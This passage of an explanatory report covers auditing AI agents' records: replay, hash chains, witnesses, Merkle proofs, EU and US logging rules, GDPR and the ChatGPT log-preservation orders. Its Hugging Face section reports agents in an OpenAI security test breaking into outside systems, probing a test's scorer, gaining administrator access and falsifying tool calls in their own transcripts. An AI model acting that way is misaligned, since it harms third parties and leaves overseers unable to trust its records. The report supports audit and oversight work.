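When the model runs again, it may make a call that it didn't make the first time, for which the trace has no recorded response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) therefore requires a rule for unmatched calls. For an audit, the safest rule is probably to stop the replay and report the difference, because an invented or current response would introduce information that the model didn't have when it made the original decision.

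#### How often replays match

Khatchadourian examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents that used simulated tools to handle invented transaction alerts and data errors. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three of its runs on 84% of the data errors, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Three runs on a negative trade price all ended in quarantine, but only one recorded a call to alert a person.

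These rates depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs all agree 43% of the time.

His logs also contain misleading entries. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered a default without marking it as one. It also recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests never included that setting. A trace should therefore keep the raw answer beside the decision that software extracted from it, along with the settings actually sent.

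A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), also recorded the tools' inputs and results. Two models each ran through 100 cases three times in July 2026. The table shows the share of a case's runs that matched its most common result, averaged across cases.

| What the comparison included | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
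| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded message to a colleague, but others change what the agent learned. In one case, all three runs called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem, but one run worded its search of past fixes differently and found nothing. The other two found an entry about 50 earlier cases.

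Agreement between runs also doesn't show whether entries are missing. In September 2026, Khatchadourian took 48 runs in which decisions and tool calls repeated perfectly, and deleted either the first call or all the calls from every record. The shortened records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools detected the deletions in 24 of the 48 runs. A comparison with a separate list, kept by the program that ran the tools, detected them in all 48. The asset manager could do a similar check by comparing its own trace with the access logs of the news archive and the price feed.

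#### Replay with and without organised records

Mao and colleagues tested whether the same files are as useful without the links between them. They took 44 records from their swap experiment and its controls, which covered 30 strategy tasks. A language model acted as auditor and had the same lookup limit for each version of a record. It had to return the exact location and hash of the requested evidence.

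| What the auditor received | Evidence located exactly | Records replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The replay reran the validation and the backtest but used the reviewing stage's saved proposal. The 44 successes therefore show that the auditor could reconstruct which strategy the system had authorised, not that a model would have made the same choices again. A replay counted as a success only if it met several conditions at once, and a patient person with unlimited lookups might have pieced together some of the unorganised files. The contrast is still striking because the two sets of files had the same contents. An asset manager who provides correct but unconnected files may be giving the auditor very little usable evidence.

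### Why repeated runs differ

A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of rounding. In a computer's standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The result can depend on the order of the additions, but the same order always gives the same result.

The order of the additions changes because providers process many customers' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing 2025 work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the number of requests in a batch can alter how the processor groups the additions, so the scores for the agent's next token depend slightly on other customers' requests. Setting a seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable, doesn't prevent this. Different hardware can also change the answers, and users often can't control which hardware they get, as *Understanding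 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out.

If "sell" and "hold" have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit of a score can reverse the decision. Agents amplify such differences, because one changed word in a query may retrieve a different article, and every later step builds on that article.

A provider could prevent most of the variation between replays. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as an engineering problem that can be solved with some loss of processing speed. Until providers offer exact repetition, an auditor should expect some replays of an accurate trace to fail, and should compare failure rates over many runs.

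### Why a matching replay doesn't clear the inputs

Suppose the agent's rule was to sell above 22 times earnings, and the database gave it the restated earnings figure of $0.95. A frozen replay returns $0.95 again, the ratio again comes to about 25, and the agent sells again. The replay matches the original run exactly, but the sale still has look-ahead. The replay also reproduces any look-ahead from the model's training. An operator who ran the test 50 times and handed over only the most profitable run could also pass the replay check.

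Replay is more informative when the auditor deliberately changes an input, as in the two-run definition. *NovaFabric* has an experimental mode for substitutions, but a changed tool output alters only the record of the rerun and doesn't reach the agent. With software that passes the changed output to the agent, the auditor could rerun the sale decision 20 times with the recorded $0.95 and 20 times with the $1.20 that investors knew in May. If the agent sold 19 times with $0.95 and twice with $1.20, the $0.95 figure almost certainly influences its decision. Similar counts would prove less, because the test covers only these two values.

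## Storing traces so that changes and gaps can be detected

Every check so far assumes that the auditor has the trace as the agent's software wrote it. Suppose the agent sold the share because the database returned the restated earnings of $0.95. Before handing over the trace, someone at the asset manager changes that entry to $1.20 and its availability time to 2 May 2024. The entry now passes the availability check, and if the trace is an ordinary text file, the auditor can't detect the change.

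An auditor needs a tamper-evident trace to have four different properties, and no single mechanism provides all of them.

| Property | Mechanism | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Hash chain whose latest hash someone else holds | Whether the entry was true when the software wrote it |
| In order | Hash chain | Whether the software wrote the entries in the order of the events |
| Complete | Witness that holds the number of records | Events that the software never recorded |
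| Made when claimed | Outside timestamp | Whether the content is older than the stamp |

### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(record_i, h_{i−1})

H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal digits, but this example uses a simpler one. It turns each record into a number, multiplies it by 7, adds three times the previous hash, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from a hash of 0.

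| Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Price, $96 | 7 × 96 + 3 × 0 = 672 | 66 |
| 2. Earnings, 95 cents | 7 × 95 + 3 × 66 = 863 | 55 |
| 3. Order, 6,000 shares | 7 × 6,000 + 3 × 55 = 42,165 | 48 |

If someone changes the earnings to 120 cents, the second hash should be 28, but the log still has 55. If they correct it to 28, the third hash is wrong, because it should then be 68 instead of 48. To hide the edit, they have to recompute every later hash, including the last, so an auditor who already has the original last hash, 48, will notice the change.

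The toy function is unsafe because it has only 101 possible results. Earnings of 196 cents would also give 55, so someone could substitute that figure without changing any hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody is known to have found two inputs that give the same result.

### Deleting a record and rebuilding the chain

An operator who holds the whole chain can delete the earnings record and recompute the hashes that follow, leaving no mismatch. The price keeps its hash of 66. The order becomes the second record, and its hash is the remainder of 7 × 6,000 + 3 × 66 = 42,198, which is 81. Every link in the new chain is correct, and nothing in it shows that the agent read an earnings figure. Removing records from the end is even easier, because the remaining hashes don't change.

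A digital signature doesn't prevent this. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This exposes changes by people without the key, such as a storage company or an intruder, but an asset manager that holds the key can also sign the shortened chain. Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity in four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and signed entries. Even the highest level doesn't rule out deletions by an operator that signs its own log.

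An outside timestamp makes it harder to backdate a record. The operator sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the record's content. Since each hash in a chain depends on all the earlier ones, a single stamp on the latest hash covers every record so far. But an operator could get a stamp for the full chain at 10:00 and another for a shortened one at 10:05, then show the auditor only the second.

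In a test on past data, a stamp on the trace is evidence only of when the test ran. A stamp on the source can show that the text existed by a certain time. If the news archive had obtained one for its snapshot on the evening of 9 May 2024, the auditor would not have to rely on the archive's own clock to know that the text existed by then.

To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the log's length and latest hash. In the example, the witness holds a length of 3 and a hash of 48. The rebuilt chain has two records and a latest hash of 81, so it doesn't match. If the log has grown since the witness last stored these values, the auditor recomputes the chain up to the third record and compares that record's hash with 48.

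This protects only what the log contained when the witness last stored its numbers. The run with the invented sale ended at 09:21. If the witness updated every hour on the hour, the operator would have had until 10:00 to rewrite the whole trace. Sending the latest hash to the witness before the simulator carries out each order would be safer.

A witness can also help expose an operator who hands over only the most profitable of 50 runs. If the operator has to register each run with the witness before it starts, the auditor can ask for the other 49. The operator could still leave some runs unregistered, so the auditor should also compare the register with records that others keep, such as the model provider's bills.

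### Finding one record among a million

To check an early record against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later link. For a log shared by many clients, this could mean handling a million records to check one sale. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

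Suppose a log has four records, A to D, with hashes a to d. The next level contains H(a, b) and H(c, d), and the root is the hash of those two. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C along with d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get H(c, d), and then hashes H(a, b) with H(c, d). If the result matches the root that the witness holds, C is in the log.

This proof needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one record in a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take 640 bytes, while a list of every record's hash would take about 34 million bytes.

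The auditor sees one record and 20 hashes, but nothing about other clients' trades. The proof also reveals the record's position, because the auditor has to know whether each hash goes on the left or the right. Eleven proofs for neighbouring positions would therefore show that the log contains nothing between the 11 steps of the sale. But to rule out entries about the sale elsewhere in the log, the auditor would still have to search the whole log or rely on an index.

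With a Merkle tree, a witness also doesn't need to read the log each time it stores a new root. A similarly short proof can show that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged.

### Separating restricted content from the log

Because these checks work on hashes, outsiders can check a log without seeing the material behind it. The operator keeps restricted content in an encrypted store that only certain people can open, and records a commitment and metadata for each item in a separate log that it can share.

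A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden content now, so that the operator can reveal it later and others can check it. The operator can compute one by hashing the content with a random number, which stops outsiders from guessing short content such as a price. For the invented sale, the two parts might look like this:

| Item | Shareable log | Restricted store |
|---|---|---|
| News article | Archive, capture time, availability time, commitment | Full text and random number |
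| Earnings figure | Database version, availability time, commitment | Query, response and random number |
| Model's answer | Model version, execution time, commitment | Full answer and random number |

The hash chain covers only the shareable log, so a witness doesn't need access to the restricted content. An auditor with permission to open the article hashes it together with its random number and compares the result with the commitment. Metadata can also be sensitive, so the database query, which might name a client, is in the restricted store.

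#### Removing content by destroying its key

Suppose the asset manager's news licence ends and the firm must delete the article. In the two-part store, the operator encrypts each item with a separate key, so it can destroy the article's key. The encrypted file and any backups become unreadable, but the commitment stays in the log and every hash still matches. If the text were stored in the chain, removing it would break the next link.

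The auditor can no longer read the article or look for the paragraph that the newspaper added in June. The log still identifies the archive and the capture time, but these are now the operator's claims about a text that nobody can open. A copy from the archive could fill the gap, because the auditor can hash it with the random number and compare the result with the commitment.

This works only if the random number has survived, so the auditor cannot test a copy if the operator destroys the number along with the key. But if the operator keeps it, anyone who obtains it can check guesses about the content. This risk is small for a long article but serious for a single price.

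An auditor also can't verify that a key is gone. The log may record that the operator destroyed it at 14:00, but somebody could have kept a copy. The operator has to plan ahead, because destroying a key that protects a thousand articles makes all of them unreadable.

### Agent Audit Trail and halo-record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. Version 01 appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires after six months.

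Each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. Each session should end with a record that contains a hash computed from all the links. Sharif recommends storing that hash in a separate system that only allows additions. If an outsider runs that system, it provides independent evidence of the records, but only from the end of each session.

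The format also makes some gaps easier to spot. Every tool response must identify the call it answers, so an auditor can see when a call has no response. For high-risk systems, the software must write a record before any action that moves money and, under the draft, should write another afterwards. If the later record is missing, the auditor can see that the system authorised the action but not what the outcome was.

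Sharif prefers to have a component separate from the agent write the records, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. He argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. His argument holds when the concern is an agent hiding its own actions, but an asset manager that runs both the agent and the gateway may want to hide something in either.

The main weakness for look-ahead is that no field records when an input became available. Even the model's name is optional. Operators may add their own fields to the description of an action, so the asset manager could include availability times, but other operators might name the field differently or leave it out.

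The draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and requires operators that keep them for debugging to use a separate, access-controlled system. This resembles the two-part store, except that the format doesn't require operators to keep the content. A trail can therefore comply with the format even if it consists of hashes of content that no longer exists.

When an operator has to delete a record, it replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash. The next record's link doesn't match the tombstone's own hash, so the checking software uses the stored hash instead and accepts the break. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, but nobody can verify it without the deleted text.

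This prevents an operator from quietly replacing one earnings figure with another. But an operator could delete an awkward record and cite privacy law as the reason, and the log would still pass the check. The tombstone also removes details such as the tool's name, which a two-part store would keep even after the operator destroyed a key. An auditor should count the tombstones and ask for evidence of the request behind each one.

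Halo-record, a free Python package by Brian Kuan, takes a simpler approach. It runs inside the agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line includes a hash of the line before it, and anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. As Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains, the chain can't show that no records are missing, so the design adds an outside witness that stores the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that a witness is needed, but the argument is sound.

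The package stores a redacted summary and hashes of the arguments. It redacts text that matches common formats for passwords, keys and personal data. This could remove a card number but might miss a client's name in an ordinary sentence, or a paragraph from a licensed article. The asset manager would have to check the summaries before sharing them.

Protected logging doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record. If each of the 11 steps in the invented sale took that long, the total would be about a tenth of a second in a nine-minute run. The slowest cases may take much longer than the median. Waiting for an outside timestamp at every step would add further delay, which an operator can reduce by timestamping records in batches.

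Insecure agent software is harder to deal with, because if an attacker can control what reaches the recorder, the chain will protect a false entry. Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects.

### The surviving records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations show that much can remain uncertain even when investigators have an enormous amount of data.

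Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, refers to a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events, although it puts the number of actions in the tens of thousands. A later account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, is worded more carefully and covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July "that we were able to recover". The company reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Nobody can calculate what share of the actions the log covers without knowing the total.

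An incomplete log is especially weak evidence that something did not happen. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases and no changes to them from the machines it examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such a finding applies only to the logs and machines the company reviewed.

Separate records at the two companies helped establish who was responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The matching findings are stronger evidence than either company's log alone because each company collected its evidence before the two compared it.

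#### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI also invited in two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The three received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

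They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided a much broader one. To estimate what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90%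 of the activity itself.

Other auditors could use the same method wherever two records overlap. Its precision depends on the sample size. With 100 messages, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The method can't detect activity missing from both records. The investigators found that some communication, which they believe was a small minority, took place outside the board.

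The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated the times of individual actions themselves and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

#### What they could not establish

At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones could not be ruled out. No successful edits to the logs after the fact were found, but these could not be ruled out either. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

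OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This fits the investigators' findings only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators guess that a model checking the agents' work would have read transcripts like the ones they received.

The accounts also differ on why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the effort went into finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. A complete log of actions might not have settled this, since both aims could lead to the same actions.

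The volume of data also made review difficult. Reading Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions at one a minute would take 12 days without a break, and many of the transcripts were far longer. Wijk and colleagues therefore left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The researchers caught several mistakes in that analysis and expect that others remain. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

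A hash chain with an outside witness could have shown whether anyone edited or deleted stored entries after the witness recorded them. It would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, because those entries were already false when the software wrote them. To find those, investigators would need records from systems the agents could not control, such as a server's log of the commands it received.

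## Duties to keep records and limits on keeping them

Some laws require operators to keep records, while other laws and many contracts limit what they may store or show to outsiders. A restriction may forbid one use of a document and permit another, so when operators sometimes say "we cannot log it", the claim is often too broad.

### Four acts a restriction can forbid

Four acts matter for an audit: storing a copy, sending it to an outside model provider, showing it to an auditor, and publishing it. Suppose the asset manager's contracts, and the privacy law that applies to it, have these effects:

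| Act | News article | Delayed price | Client's name in a database query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Until the licence ends | Yes | As long as the purpose requires |
| Send to a model provider | If the provider doesn't train on it | Yes | Under a data-processing contract |
| Show to an auditor | At the firm's office | If the auditor has a licence too | If the audit needs it |
| Publish | No | No | No |

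Under these terms, the firm may not publish any of the three items, but it may store all of them for a time, and an auditor can see each one under certain conditions. The firm would therefore be wrong to blame the licence if it kept no copy of the article. An accurate statement of a restriction would identify the forbidden act, the clause that forbids it, and how long the ban lasts.

The auditor can also use the second act to test such claims. The agent's model runs on an outside provider's servers, so the article left the firm as soon as it entered the prompt. If the firm claims that its licence forbids any disclosure to third parties, either the licence has an exception or the firm has already breached it. The provider may also have kept a copy of the prompt for a while, so sending can involve storing too.

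### What real terms permit

Fonseca's market data licences follow the most common pattern, letting him store the data and run his checker on them but not pass them on. Wharton Research Data Services, through which many universities get financial databases, has similar terms. They limit the data to academic, non-commercial work by subscribers and prohibit redistribution. A researcher can therefore save an extract for a study but can't email it to an auditor who has no subscription. An auditor at another subscribing university could run the same query, though the database may have changed since the study.

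Under the developer policy of the social network X, people who share a dataset of posts may generally pass on only the numbers that identify the posts and users. The recipient then has to fetch each post from X. If a post has since been deleted by its author, an auditor will have only its number. The policy also requires developers to delete their stored copies of posts that users have removed, so the operator may no longer have the text either.

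Sending medical records to a language-model service can breach a data use agreement. PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a large set of de-identified hospital records, to researchers who complete training and sign such an agreement. In a 2023 notice, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, PhysioNet said the agreement bars researchers from sending the records to third parties, including through ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. The notice suggested some cloud services they could use instead, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off. The same model could therefore be forbidden through one service and acceptable through another, which is another reason to record the access route.

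An auditor who completes the training and signs the agreement can get these records directly from PhysioNet, so the researcher needs to supply only the dataset version and record numbers. The researcher has to protect any prompts that contain patient notes as strictly as the notes themselves.

### The EU's logging duty

Other rules require operators to keep records. The broadest for AI systems is in the European Union's AI Act, which puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

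The Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. These roles apply to the whole system, so a bank that builds a loan-scoring agent on another company's model is normally the system's provider. If the bank also uses the agent itself, it is the deployer too. The model company has separate duties.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits the duty to logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" and allows other law, particularly data-protection law, to set a different period. The firm's copy of *Article 26* has nearly the same wording for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already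 requires of them.

The first qualification matters for hosted models because the exact build that answered the bank's request may appear only in the model company's logs, which the bank doesn't control. The bank could comply with Articles 19 and 26 and still be unable to show an auditor which weights produced a decision.

Six months is also short for an audit. If a high-risk system made a decision on 12 November 2026 and the minimum applied, its operator could delete the log in mid-May 2027. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical mortgage case in which the bank discovers the bad advice only months later.

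#### What the articles leave open

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognise faces from a distance. Article 12 requires those logs to include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, it gives only the three purposes that logging must serve. An operator could satisfy them without recording when any input became available.

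Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evidence either. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could alter them unnoticed, and recommends signing each action with a key the agent doesn't hold. The author is developing software that does this. The advice is sensible, but the claim that any design based on these principles will satisfy Article 12 is overstated, because a signed log could still omit events the Act requires it to record.

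*Article 12* concerns events in the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions isn't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. For the invented sale, that would mean recording both the risk officer's approval and what the officer saw before approving the order.

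#### Which systems it covers, and when

The invented agent is probably outside the duty. Help Net Security tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", but its examples are agents that score credit applications, filter job applicants, price insurance or make similar decisions about people. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing but not share trading.

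The duty also doesn't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is less clear. A bank that puts its agent into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never come under Article 12.

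### The unfinished logging standards

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards matter because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The first such standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), but not logging.

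Two documents are meant to fill the gap for logging.

| Document | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | European draft tied to Article 12 | Open for comments and voting from 28 May 2026, with publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard on AI system logging, on which the European draft relies | Final draft by June 2026 |

Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither standard was final. An undated project page from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*, already lists the international document as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but that number alone doesn't prove it has been published. The page lists the European version as a final draft.

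CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets European standards bodies save some time by skipping the last formal vote if the first one is positive. The Commission still has to review the text, and the planned publication is about six months before the duty starts in December 2027.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is more useful to an auditor than the Act because it defines traceability. Logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks don't cover look-ahead. In a test set in May 2024, an agent could read the restated $0.95 and still meet both conditions.

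If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the operator to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. That could take much longer than six months, since a patient, for example, might discover a wrong diagnosis only years later.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft lists errors, retries, fallbacks and escalations among the things to log, which would capture the timed-out search and the refused price request in the invented trace. It prescribes no fixed format. An outside party may access the logs only if it has permission, keeps them secure and deletes them once it no longer needs them. An auditor would therefore also have to plan for deletion, and should record its findings in a form that stays useful without the logs.

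### American rules for brokers and advisers

Financial law has required records for much longer. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets how long broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, must keep their records. For business communications, the period is three years. Rule 17a-3 requires them to record each order's terms and times. These records would show when someone ordered the sale of 6,000 shares, but not what the agent had read.

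Since 2023, broker-dealers have been able to store electronic records either in a format that prevents rewriting and erasure or in a system that keeps an audit trail. The audit trail must record every change and deletion, the time of each, the identity of the person responsible where that applies, and enough information to re-create the original. If an employee changed the agent's earnings figure from $0.95 to $1.20, the system would have to preserve the $0.95, the time of the change and the employee's name.

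This rule is much more specific than the AI Act about protecting a record, though it doesn't require an outside witness. It is less clear about which parts of a model's activity count as records. An answer that a broker sends to a client is a business communication, but an internal prompt is harder to classify because the rule's wording predates language models and doesn't mention messages to a machine.

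The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American broker-dealers, suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it says this can include storing logs of both and tracking which model version they used and when. FINRA also warns that long chains of steps can make an AI agent's results hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track the agent's actions and decisions. The report creates no new legal duties, but FINRA told firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

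An asset manager is more likely to be an investment adviser than a broker-dealer, and advisers fall under a different SEC rule. Rule 204-2 requires registered advisers to keep, generally for five years, the records that support any performance they advertise, including hypothetical performance such as backtest results. If the invented firm showed clients the returns from its test, it would need records showing how it calculated them. The rule doesn't mention availability times, but the advertised return depends on the simulated sale, and a firm that can't show what its agent read would struggle to explain why that sale took place.

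A legal duty to keep records doesn't cancel a licence. If a rule requires a firm to keep records for five years and its news licence requires deletion after one, the firm can't comply with both. Many contracts contain an exception for copies that the law requires. The firm has to ask for it before the test, when it can still choose another archive.

### Personal data in a trace

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the storage and use of information about identifiable people. In the invented trace, this includes the client's name in a database query and the news item about an accountant who doubts the company's revenue figures. Most of the trace is unaffected, because a company's earnings and share price don't concern a person.

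Under the principle of data minimisation, an operator may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long it may keep that data. The operator can still keep an audit trail, but it must have a reason for each field it records. An auditor checking for look-ahead needs to know that the agent queried the database and what the query returned. The auditor does not need the client's name for this check, so the operator could replace it with a code before the query reaches the model. Removing the name only from the log would make the log differ from what the model received.

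People can also ask an operator to erase their data. The operator can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for legal claims or must process it under EU or national law. A bank with a high-risk system will therefore be able to cite the six-month minimum for keeping logs, whereas a firm that logs voluntarily needs another ground for refusing.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, which makes the two laws awkward to apply together. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A sensible way to apply both laws is to keep the log for the full period but include as little personal data as its purpose allows.

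#### Whether a hash is still personal data

European regulators have generally rejected the idea that an operator can avoid these rules by keeping only a hash of the client's details. In a 2019 paper, the Spanish data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, treated hashing as pseudonymisation, which means replacing a person's details with a substitute that someone could still link back to the person. Pseudonymised data are still personal data for anyone who can make the link. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a similar position in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains.

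People can work out a short input from its hash by guessing. If client numbers have six digits, there are only a million of them, so a computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try them all in one second and find the number behind any hash in the log.

The random number in a commitment prevents this, but the asset manager holds both that number and the client's details, so it can still link the commitment to the client. The commitment therefore remains personal data for the firm. If the firm deletes the details and the random number, the value left in the log may no longer relate to anyone identifiable, provided nothing else in the entry points to the client. An exact time and an unusual order could together be enough to identify the client.

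The answer can differ for an outsider. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data aren't automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. It depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. A witness that stores only the log's length and latest hash almost certainly has no such means. It is less clear whether an auditor who gets the whole shareable log, with times and database names, does.

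These rules may change. Arthur Cox reported in December 2026 that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had agreed its negotiating position on a proposal to simplify data-protection law. That agreement doesn't alter the present rules.

### The orders on ChatGPT's output logs

In one American lawsuit, the duty to keep records conflicted directly with the duty to delete them. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. Other news organisations brought similar claims in the same federal court in New York. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI was deleting some of those logs because it normally removed conversations within 30 days of users erasing them.

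| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete |
| 26 June 2025 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds the order |
| 9 October 2025 | Wang approves an agreement that ends the general duty for new logs as of 26 September |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations |
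| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds the order on the sample |

The first order required OpenAI to store the logs separately from its other data, even when a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, for whom OpenAI had no stored logs to preserve.

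The October agreement let OpenAI resume its usual deletions, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue saving logs from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. OpenAI could therefore still hold a conversation that a user had deleted in June 2025, even after the general duty to preserve logs had ended.

The dispute over the sample was about showing records, the third act. The news organisations had asked for far more, and the two sides had settled on 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Conversations that don't reproduce any article can also matter to OpenAI's fair use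 defence, because they help show what people normally use ChatGPT for. An auditor has a similar reason to ask for unused search results as well as the ones the operator considers relevant.

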